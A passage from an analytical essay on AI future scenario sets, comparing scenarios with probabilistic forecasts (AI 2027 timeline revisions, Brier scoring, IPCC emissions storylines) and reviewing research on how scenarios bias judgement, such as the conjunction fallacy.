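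Bouchard found a second problem in the same question. The panel had predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23 per cent, as that scenario's probability. An expected vote share can be very different from a probability. Suppose Maria gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, and expects 80 per cent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 per cent if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5 per cent, more than twice her probability. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. It had good reason to ask about votes, because someone can count them in 2030 and reward the accurate forecasters, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid.

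One question in the panel's survey of April and May 2026 used a scale instead of stories. The scale, from the statistician Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. AI can be at only one level at a time, so the probabilities are coherent and people can compare them from year to year. But level 9 could describe a world where everyone shares the benefits of AI or one where a single firm takes them all.

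### Pathways with questions and dates

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, combined stories with forecasts in its AI Pathways project, which describes two futures. In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems that assist them without acting on their own. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, progress comes from many groups at once and favours technologies that protect people. The institute then worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each future, and offered $5,000 for the best comments.

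The two pathways could both happen, since people in a decentralised world might well prefer AI tools to AI agents, and many possible futures resemble neither. Each question covers only one milestone, so we can't infer from the questions how likely a whole pathway is. The prize rewarded good comments, which suits a project meant to get people thinking about neglected futures.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much closer to a forecast. It follows a single pathway almost month by month, with AI taking over AI research during 2027. The story splits near the end, depending on whether the leading company slows down. The authors tried to make it as accurate as they could, but 2027 was only the year they considered most likely when they published it. Their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50 per cent chance, were somewhat later.

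Many readers missed this distinction. In December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported that its typical dates were May 2031 for the automation of coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and called this a delay of about four years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, responded that their estimates had shifted gradually. Part of the confusion was about whose estimates the model showed. It had used Eli Lifland's settings by default, and the group switched to those of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who expected earlier dates.

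The dates then moved closer again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, it moved slightly earlier still (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The largest change came in November, after METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI can do, reported on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could replace a company's whole human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows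 development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version of METR's report, saying the data could help competitors.

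These revisions show why probabilities are useful. Mowshowitz mentions that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one that occurred only about a 4 per cent chance. With that number, readers can see why a single report moved the forecast so far, and can ask whether 4 per cent was too low. They can't do the same for GO-Science's Take-Off scenario. The same news presumably made it more likely, but nobody has stated by how much.

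*AI 2027* also has a disadvantage that a scenario set would avoid. Readers remember its date and story together, and may think that a change in one discredits the other. If AI took over AI research in 2031 just as the story describes, *AI 2027* would still have been right about nearly everything a government needs to prepare for, even though it had the wrong year.

### What prevents a set from adding up to 100 per cent

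Probabilities make sense for a list of outcomes if exactly one of them will happen, which requires that no two can happen together and that the list leaves none out. Most scenario sets meet neither condition. GO-Science says that its five futures can mix and that others are possible, so if an expert gave each of them 20 per cent, the total of 100 per cent would be meaningless.

Aaronson and Barak's five worlds come closer, because each question in their flowchart has an answer in every future. But their readers disagreed about whether a future of joyful AIs without humans would be good, so two people could watch the same events and place them in different worlds.

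A detailed end state is unlikely to come true exactly, so a useful probability has to cover the end state and everything sufficiently like it. "Sufficiently like it" needs a definition, which can be based on distance. Forecasters assign each possible outcome to the nearest end state, or to a "none of these" category if it is far from all of them. The resulting categories are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, even though the original stories were not.

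### A worked forecast

One of the small AI sets from earlier shows how this works. We can call its three worlds Shared Automation (fast progress, labour replaced, many owners), Utility (fast progress, jobs kept, few owners) and Toolbox (slow progress, jobs kept, many owners), and score each dimension from 1 to 5:

| End state | Progress (5 = fastest) | Labour replaced (5 = nearly all) | Owners (1 = one, 5 = thousands) |
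|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Automation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Utility | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Toolbox | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The distance between an outcome x and an end state s is the sum of the gaps between their scores, with a weight w for each dimension:

D(x, s) = Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − sᵢ|

Every weight starts at 1. An outcome belongs to the nearest end state if it is at most three steps away, and otherwise to "none of these". Each end state then covers 20 of the 125 possible sets of scores, leaving 65 for "none of these".

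Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, think that only five outcomes are worth considering. The last three columns show where each outcome belongs when all dimensions count equally, when jobs count double, and when ownership counts double. (With a doubled weight, the greatest possible distance rises from 12 to 16, so the limit rises in proportion from three steps to four.)

| Progress, labour, owners | Ana | Ben | Equal weights | Jobs double | Ownership double |
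|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4 | 20% | 50% | Shared Automation | Shared Automation | Shared Automation |
| 5, 5, 1 | 30% | 10% | None | Shared Automation | Utility |
| 4, 2, 2 | 20% | 20% | Utility | Utility | Utility |
| 2, 1, 4 | 15% | 10% | Toolbox | Toolbox | Toolbox |
| 3, 3, 3 | 15% | 10% | None | None | None |

In the second outcome, AI has replaced nearly all labour and one company owns everything. With equal weights, it is four steps from both Shared Automation and Utility, which is too far to count as either. If jobs count double, it falls under Shared Automation, even though ownership isn't shared, and if ownership counts double, it falls under Utility, even though hardly anyone has a job. Ana's probability for Shared Automation is therefore 50 per cent if jobs count double and 20 per cent under the other two weightings, although her beliefs about 2045 don't change.

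In 2045 someone can score the forecasts with the Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each category, the scorer takes the forecast probability p, subtracts 1 if the category came true or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum over all categories:

B = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here oₖ is 1 if category k occurs and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Giving four categories equal probability always scores 0.75. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes p but reports q, the expected score is Σ(qₖ − pₖ)² + Σpₖ(1 − pₖ). The second sum doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

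Now suppose that the second outcome happens, with one owner and almost no jobs. Ana gave it 30 per cent and Ben only 10.

| Weights | What 2045 counts as | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None of these | 0.405 | 0.94 |
| Jobs double | Shared Automation | 0.335 | 0.22 |
| Ownership double | Utility | 0.335 | 0.76 |

Ana wins easily under two of the measures. Ben wins under the third because he expected a world of replaced labour with many owners, which this measure puts in the same category as the world that happened. Someone who set the weights in 2045 could therefore decide which of them wins.

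The makers of a scenario set should fix the weights before anyone forecasts. An employment ministry has good reason to count jobs double, but it should tell readers that its "Shared Automation" includes a world with one owner. It is even better to collect probabilities for the underlying scores, as in Ana's and Ben's columns, and let users group the outcomes as they like. If the probability of an end state changes a lot from one reasonable measure to another, it mostly reflects the measure, and the makers should say so.

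Another common way to measure distance is to square the gaps before adding them. This never changes which world is nearest if all the worlds' scores are at the ends of the scales, as they are for these three, which is a small advantage of pure types. Squaring can change the result when end states have middling scores. For example, an outcome might differ from one world by three steps on a single dimension, and from another by one step on each of four dimensions. It is nearer to the first if we add the steps (3 against 4), but nearer to the second if we add their squares (9 against 4).

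Two problems remain even with a fixed distance. The Brier rule gives no credit for a near miss, so a forecaster who expected the category next to the right one scores as badly as one who expected the opposite. Each set also produces only one result, perhaps decades later, which is very little evidence of anyone's skill. A team could get more evidence by repeating the exercise for 2028, 2030 and 2035, though the results would be correlated.

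Frase could argue that exterminism would be terrible without estimating how likely it was. But a department that divides its budget among preparations for several futures already implies some view of how likely they are, and it should be able to explain that view if it spends nine-tenths of the money on one scenario.

### Smaller questions

Forecasters can also drop the end states and predict one dimension at a time, which gives results much sooner. In the spring of 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

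Enough questions of this kind give forecasters a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. This is a useful warning for anyone who relies on such panels, and a scenario set without probabilities could not have provided it.

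However, the probabilities of single dimensions don't determine the probability of a whole world. If fast progress and replaced labour each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 50 per cent. People may also agree about a measurement and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how strongly they think gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, indicate progress towards human-level AI.

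Conditional forecasts keep the scenarios but estimate what would follow from each. In May and June 2026 the panel considered the risk of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The next survey, in June and July, covered benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. The forecasts for life satisfaction hardly differ between the two scenarios.

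A stress test needs this kind of information, but not estimates of how likely the scenarios are. The information may even matter more than the probabilities. Karger and colleagues found that economists and other experts disagree about the economy of 2050 mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. Under rapid progress, economists' combined forecasts for growth around 2030 run from 1.2 to 6.4 per cent a year, a wider range than when they forecast without assuming a scenario.

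Conditional forecasts are hard to check, though, because only one of the conditions will come true and nobody can score the forecasts for the others. They are also easy to mistake for statements about causes, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes. For example, AI progress might be slow because a war has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. A forecaster who considers this likely will predict more deaths and less growth in the slow scenario, and a reader may conclude that slow AI progress is dangerous when the danger comes from the war. Specifying the cause of the slowdown would help but would require more scenarios.

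The remaining option is to watch for early signs of each end state. The AI Futures Project now tracks how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and how fast those companies' revenue grows. It adopted these signs because nobody knows what length of software task would show that AI can replace programmers altogether. Watching for signs suits teams that dislike probabilities, but a sign is useful only if it is more likely in some end states than in others. A collapse in graduate hiring, for example, occurs in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so a department that saw one would know that either might be coming, but not which.

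A team can say how strongly a sign favours one end state over another without giving probabilities for the end states. Suppose the team thinks a collapse in graduate hiring by 2030 has a 60 per cent chance if the world is heading for Shared Automation, and a 20 per cent chance if it is heading for Utility. If the collapse happens, the odds of Shared Automation against Utility triple, whatever they were before. Someone who started at even odds should move to three to one, and someone who started at one to nine, to one to three. GO-Science could publish such ratios for its scenarios without saying how likely any of them is.

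## What does a set reveal about its makers' assumptions?

Makers who decline to give probabilities still leave traces of what they believe. If AI replaces most workers in every world of a set, the makers either expect this or have chosen to assume it, and readers can notice the pattern without knowing how the set came about. Five questions bring out most of what there is to find:

1. What varies? These are the dimensions, which makers usually name.
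2. What is the same in every scenario? Makers seldom list this, so readers have to compare the stories.
3. Which combinations are missing?
4. Who acts? Some people in the stories make decisions, while others only live with the results.
5. Which names carry praise or blame?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) ask similar questions about AI manifestos. They also ask who wins and who loses, which is a useful addition to the fourth question.

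### Frase and the British officials side by side

Frase's four futures and GO-Science's 2026 scenarios both deal with AI and work, but their makers fixed very different things.

| Question | Frase's four futures | GO-Science's five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Abundance or scarcity, equality or hierarchy | Six scores, from capability to international cooperation |
| What is constant? | Machines do all the work and have no goals of their own | AI is better than in mid-2026, Britain adopts no new policy, and office jobs suffer more than manual or caring ones |
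| What is missing? | Any world where most people still work for a living | Heavy job losses with widely spread ownership, and very capable AI that few employers use |
| Who acts? | Owners, the state and sometimes the poor | Companies, foreign governments, criminals and, in Take-Off, AI itself |
| Which names praise or blame? | "Exterminism", and "communism" in either direction | "Augmented Growth" |

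Frase's two-by-two grid has no empty cells, so its gaps appear only when automation is added as a third axis. The British set's gaps appear in its scores. Both scenarios that score above 3 for job displacement score only 1 or 2 for distribution, so whenever AI replaces many workers in these scenarios, a few companies own the best AI. The British set therefore has no counterpart to Frase's communism, and Frase has none to Augmented Growth, where most people keep their jobs.

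Readers should be careful about what they infer from such gaps. Any two of GO-Science's dimensions allow 25 pairs of scores, and five scenarios can show at most five of them, so most pairs must be missing. Even the link between job losses and concentrated ownership rests on only two scenarios. If officials had chosen the type of ownership in each by tossing a coin, the two would have matched half the time. The pattern is a reason to ask the makers about their assumptions, which GO-Science partly explains in its annex on how the dimensions interact.

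The constants in a set, meaning what stays the same across its scenarios, are easier to find by comparing it with another set made for the same date. In the British set, manual and caring jobs have an advantage over office work, which can pass for common sense when the set is read alone. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, also for 2030, AI outperforms people at most physical tasks too. A constant can be a declared rule, like GO-Science's decision to freeze British policy, a belief, or something nobody thought about, and readers can't tell which from the stories alone.

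Trying a different name for a scenario can show what its makers assumed. GO-Science called one of its 2023 scenarios AI Disappoints, but a typist who kept her job in that world might be pleased with it. Tegmark's "enslaved god" makes confining an AI sound like a wrong done to it, while an engineer could describe the same arrangement as a system under control.

### The fossil-fuel futures that the climate panel left thin

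The best evidence that missing combinations matter comes from the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) released in 2000. According to Lloyd and Schweizer (2013), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, the scenario writers started from a grid, with globalisation or regional blocs on one axis and conventional or sustainable development on the other. They then met as a group to fill in population, economic growth, energy use and other details for each of the four worlds. They gave A2, one of the conventional worlds, slow economic growth, a large population and cheap fossil fuels, and they gave B1, one of the sustainable worlds, fast economic growth, a small population and a shift away from fossil fuels.

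Half of the worlds were therefore sustainable by design, before anyone had checked how well the parts of such a world supported one another. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, checked this with cross-impact balance, which scores how each value helps or hinders the others. They tested 1,728 combinations and found that many more high-emission futures than low-emission ones were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent. The four published storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set under-represented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

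Schweizer and Kriegler then repeatedly changed the scores to test whether the result depended on a few debatable judgements. High-emission futures remained dominant. Sustainable futures became fully or almost fully consistent only when global environmental policy strongly discouraged fossil fuels and encouraged efficient energy use. Anyone who planned around B1 was therefore assuming strong policies, perhaps without knowing it.

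The grid explains part of the imbalance, and politics may explain more. The climate policy researchers Bastien Girod and Thomas Flüeler, whom Lloyd and Schweizer quote, point out that governments review the panel's reports. Each government would like the storyline closest to its own worldview to lead to low emissions. While approving the summary, the IPCC also merged two groups of scenarios, one based on coal and the other on unconventional oil and gas, into a single "fossil intensive" group. That does not prove a political motive, since a short summary needs fewer scenarios anyway.

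The IPCC openly left out worlds that collapse into chaos, explaining that emissions might be low there and people would have more urgent problems. Readers can disagree with that reason, but the IPCC gave none for the shortage of carbon-intensive futures.

None of this shows that the missing futures were likely. The number of consistent futures of a given kind depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the values, and emissions in recent years have mostly followed a middle course. Lloyd and Schweizer claim only that the scenario writers of the 1990s already had enough information to see how easily high emissions could arise without climate policy. Schweizer worked on both papers, so this is not an independent assessment. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict, an outside reader, agreed that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, but thought it would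 work better alongside techniques that ensure variety.

### The same bomb in another decade

*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) is about a much larger constant, society itself. Its argument starts from the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the mid-1930s, and German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, at the end of a world war. An arms race between two blocs followed.

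Suppose the same discoveries had come in the early 1930s. The bomb would have entered a world of mass unemployment, with Hitler on the rise and Japan expanding in Asia. There might have been short nuclear wars, or the danger might have frightened governments into diplomacy. Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim to know which. They argue that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives and what the world is like then, so we can't foresee them by studying the technology alone. For example, a set of four scenarios about the power and cost of atomic bombs would have missed the Cold War if all four were set in the Europe of 1935.

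They propose writing two sets, one about AI and one about the setting where people will use it, then "injecting" each AI scenario into each setting. In their example, the AI is a tool that finds links between distant fields of research, and the setting is a university. If the university pushes its departments to work together, the tool speeds up collaboration, though researchers may come to rely on it too much. If departments keep to themselves, hardly anyone adopts the tool, however good it is.

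Their complaint fits some AI sets better than others, and they did not survey any to see how common the fault is. The OECD's four trajectories and the Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios vary only what AI can do. Frase keeps the technology fixed and varies the society, describing four. Combining the OECD's four trajectories with the four societies of Foresight Futures, the older British grid, would give sixteen worlds. If AI progress accelerated under World Markets, firms would presumably adopt AI as quickly as was profitable, whereas under Local Stewardship some districts might refuse it.

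Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide better evidence that writers on AI neglect society. They reviewed research on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals and found 233 records, which fell to 81 after they removed duplicates and papers that barely dealt with the subject. At least two of them read each remaining paper. The papers rarely considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or how people might respond. However, these were peer-reviewed papers on one kind of danger, not scenario sets, whose makers often do include ownership or regulation.

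Injection has its own difficulty, because the two sets are not independent. The war helped to produce the bomb as well as determine its use, and a government might never have paid for so large a project during the Depression. Similarly, a long recession would probably cut spending on AI, so a scenario that combines a slump with rapid AI progress needs an explanation of how both could happen. Virmajoki and Laakkonen do want scenario makers to check that each pairing is plausible, but in practice this adds another consistency check, with all the judgements that involves.

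### Do visions of AI serve the people who write them?

Some critics go further and argue that what people leave out of the future follows from who they are. They often use the term "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, developed to describe a shared, publicly promoted vision of a good society that technology will help bring about.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, each chosen to represent one camp. The first was *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. The second was *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen. The third was the research philosophy published in 2022 by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group critical of the AI industry.

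Andreessen, who makes money by backing new companies, portrays entrepreneurs as the heroes and regulators as the obstacle. DAIR, which works with marginalised communities, wants those communities to shape technology and to be free to refuse it. Both give the main role to people they work with. MIRI fits this pattern less well because it asks governments to halt or strictly control the technology.

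One text per camp is a small sample, and organisations sound least like their opponents in their manifestos. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that all three camps treat the path of AI as predetermined, but this contradicts their own report that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked at two company visions from the autumn of 2024. One was *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The other was *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett found four moves in both:

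- The writer declines the role of prophet and then prophesies.
- Very capable AI appears as the natural next step in human history.
- The writer admits real risks, but within a story that remains optimistic.
- The companies that build AI seem indispensable to a good outcome, though the writer doesn't present them as businesses.

The two companies are rivals with good reasons to sound different, so Barkett infers that the shared pattern comes at least partly from the position they both occupy. Barkett accepts that imitation and common market pressures may also contribute.

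This inference is hard to assess because the study includes no writer from outside the industry. GO-Science and Kahn and Wiener, who weren't selling AI, also disclaimed prediction and then predicted, so the first move may just be a habit of people who write about the future. The fourth move is stronger evidence, because it serves an interest that civil servants don't have. Comparing the essays with similar ones by academics or trade unionists would help to distinguish habit from interest. Barkett did not study how readers responded, so the essays may have persuaded fewer people than their style suggests.

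Someone's stake in a claim is also a poor reason to reject it. A drug company benefits from saying that its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. The company's stake is a good reason for a buyer to check the trials. There are no trials for a vision of 2045, so suspicion is more understandable, but it still doesn't show that the vision is wrong.

The critics also write from a position of their own. Bareis and colleagues conclude that people should pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society embeds AI, which is what researchers in their field study. This overlap is not a reason to reject their conclusion, and the people they criticise should be judged by the same standard.

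A defender of scenario sets can also argue that every analysis is selective. *Technology Futures*, a summary from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, accepts that no picture of a technological future is objective and asks authors to disclose their values, agendas and interests. Weber acknowledged the same thing when he defined the ideal type by its one-sidedness. An exaggerated type has the advantage that its selectivity is easier to see than a moderate scenario's. Anyone can see that Frase cares about class and resources, whereas a sober description of 2030 can look like a neutral summary of the evidence.

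This defence works for traits the author exaggerates, but not for those the author takes for granted. Frase assumes that his machines are obedient, and a reader busy arguing about class may never notice the assumption.

### What the makers find out

People who build scenarios often say that the work exposes their own assumptions, but some methods do this better than others. Joseph Alcamo, who came up with the idea of linking written storylines to computer models, admitted that storyline writers usually leave their assumptions and mental models "unstated", which makes the storylines difficult or impossible for others to reproduce (quoted in Lloyd and Schweizer).

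Scoring each influence separately brings out more of the participants' assumptions. If one member of a panel thinks that fast AI progress strongly promotes job losses and another thinks it slightly hinders them, both have to explain why. The group may then discover that one was imagining AI that replaces accountants and the other AI that assists them. But if everyone writes +2, the panel moves on to the next cell, and a factor that nobody listed has no cell. The exercise therefore reveals assumptions on which the participants differ, while those they all share can go unmentioned throughout.

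American energy forecasters seem to have shared an assumption that efficiency would matter little. Lloyd and Schweizer report that projections of energy demand for the year 2000, including some made as late as 1980, underestimated how widely people would adopt efficient technology. Energy had been cheap for most of the forecasters' careers, and efficiency had not mattered much. More discussion among them would probably not have corrected the assumption.

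Makers leave other assumptions unstated even though they know about them. Growth in income and education tends to slow population growth, but this depends on whether women share in the gains. Lloyd and Schweizer explain in a footnote that the scenarios don't mention equality between the sexes because it is controversial among the governments that approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports. A reader who noticed the omission could easily conclude, wrongly, that the makers had overlooked the issue.

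### Finding what everyone missed

Asking outside critics to review a set is the easiest remedy, and some evidence suggests that their comments change sets. GO-Science added a dimension and the Centre for Future Generations added an ending in response to reviewers' comments, though Aaronson kept to five worlds when a reader proposed adding one about cyborgs. These cases show that critics find gaps, but not that the revised sets led to better decisions.

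A varied panel can find gaps earlier, particularly if its members answer separately. Lloyd and Schweizer describe a later climate study by Schweizer and Brian O'Neill in which 25 experts independently answered an online survey about which social factors mattered most. They gave priority to the quality of governance, which earlier climate scenarios had treated superficially, and it became one of 13 factors with three values each. Specialists, most of whom had never modelled governance themselves, then supplied 1,404 scores, with each specialist scoring only the part of the table they knew about. A computer checked all of the roughly 1.5 million combinations. In the 1,000 most consistent, governance had a key role in how hard it would be for societies to adapt to climate change.

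Lloyd and Schweizer think that a workshop would probably have lost this information, because group pressure leads people to keep unusual knowledge to themselves. They cite a 1978 study in which combining people's separate judgements gave better results than any form of discussion, although the experts had more faith in meeting face to face. However, that study concerned estimates of probability, and nobody ran a workshop on the climate factors for comparison. Separate answers also preserve an unusual opinion only if someone on the panel holds it, so if twenty-five economists all take free trade for granted, none of their answers will question it.

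The third remedy is to build a missing combination on purpose. *What scenarios are you missing?* (Scheele, Kearney and colleagues, 2018) proposes a version of this for organisations, drawing on poststructuralism, a school of philosophy concerned with what accepted accounts exclude. There is good reason to include worlds that a panel has rejected. Postma and Liebl, quoted by Lloyd and Schweizer, were struck by how often things happen that scenario builders had left out or had excluded as "logically impossible" or "inconsistent". But no trial seems to have compared plans made with and without this step.

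The British set shows what a department might gain from it. The retraining scheme described earlier ran short of money in Transformation Economy because revenue from wage taxes fell. An official who read only the five published scenarios would probably suggest taxing the AI companies instead, since a few companies own the leading systems in both worlds with heavy job losses. In the missing world, AI replaces just as many office workers, but the systems are free to download and thousands of small firms sell services based on them. Competition passes most of the gains to customers as lower prices, and no large company is left to tax. The official would have to raise the money another way, perhaps through a sales tax, and would have learned that the plan to tax AI companies depended on concentrated ownership.

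## Do scenarios improve judgement or distort it?

Reading about a world without office jobs might prepare someone for it or only convince them that it is coming. Psychologists and management researchers have tested such effects for more than forty years. Some found that scenarios made people allow for a wider range of outcomes, while others found that they made people more confident in forecasts that were no better, or even worse. Hardly any of the experiments used exaggerated end states, and none seems to have tested a full set about AI.

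### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

In April 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in British Columbia about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. An earthquake is only one possible cause of a flood, so the first estimate should have been at least as high as the second.

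In July the two psychologists put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The averages, published in 1983, are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers:

| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes the flood | 3.1% |
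| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination more likely than one of its parts. Each person in these studies saw only one version of a question, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

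A different defence is possible because separate groups answered the two questions, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. If so, the story improved the second group's judgement, and the first group's answers to the shorter question were mistaken.

That defence doesn't work when people see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second. In another group, the second statement gave the age of an unrelated Mr G. instead, and only 29 per cent made the error, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to account for about half of the errors.

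This matters for scenario sets because their makers look for features that support one another. A world that passes a consistency check may well be more likely than a random mix of features, but the causal links between its features can also make readers rate the whole world as more likely than one of its parts. For example, someone makes the forecasters' mistake if they give "AI replaces most office workers by 2030" a 20 per cent chance but "AI replaces most office workers by 2030 and their lost spending halts growth" a 25 per cent chance.

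The wording of the question may partly explain the error. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins describes the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Asking for percentages is not enough to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, and 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. Pointing out that one event includes the other may work better. In a similar problem about dice, 76 per cent of 88 students accepted that argument when they saw it written out.

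Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible or set bounds on a probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. They also warned that a story makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing.

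### When the probabilities add up to more than one

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In an experiment that John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. But the effect can reverse if the outcome is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. Those who had to picture vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, rated their risk lower than those who pictured familiar ones, such as headaches. By analogy, a reader might overestimate the likelihood of Frase's walled enclaves, which are easy to picture, and underestimate that of a world run by incomprehensible machines.

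Describing a good future vividly doesn't necessarily make it seem more likely. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test of climate messages with 1,654 participants. In an unplanned analysis, people who got the narrative messages thought the desirable future less likely. People who thought either the good or the bad future was likely tended to support climate policy more, so the narrative messages may have weakened support by making the good future seem less likely, even if they strengthened it in another way.

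In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to consider how the politics of countries such as Canada might develop, then breaking the broad possibilities into more detailed scenarios. The experts found something believable in many of the scenarios and raised their probabilities, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually the better forecasters, but they inflated their estimates more than those who relied on one big idea.

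A total above one is incoherent because only one of the outcomes can happen. Suppose an expert gives four such futures 40, 35, 30 and 25 per cent, which makes 130. By her own figures, £40 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the first future occurs, and the other tickets are worth £35, £30 and £25. If she buys all four she pays £130, and exactly one ticket pays out. She loses £30 whatever happens, so we don't need to wait for the outcome to know that her probabilities are wrong. (The same total would be acceptable for scenarios that can overlap, like GO-Science's.)

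People underestimate the probability of futures that nobody has described. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which hospitality managers judged a diagram of the possible causes of a failure. The researchers had removed six of the twelve causes from one branch. The managers should have moved the probability of those six to the category "all other", but they moved very little of it. For the same reason, people will probably underestimate a "none of these" option in a set of AI scenarios.

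One remedy, which Haran tested, is to show forecasters the entire range of possible values, split into intervals, and have them give each interval a probability so that the total is 100 per cent. This guarantees that the probabilities are coherent, but they can still be wrong. For example, if a scenario set contains three versions of collapse and one of growth, readers may give collapse too high a probability because they have read more about it.

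### Wider ranges and changed minds

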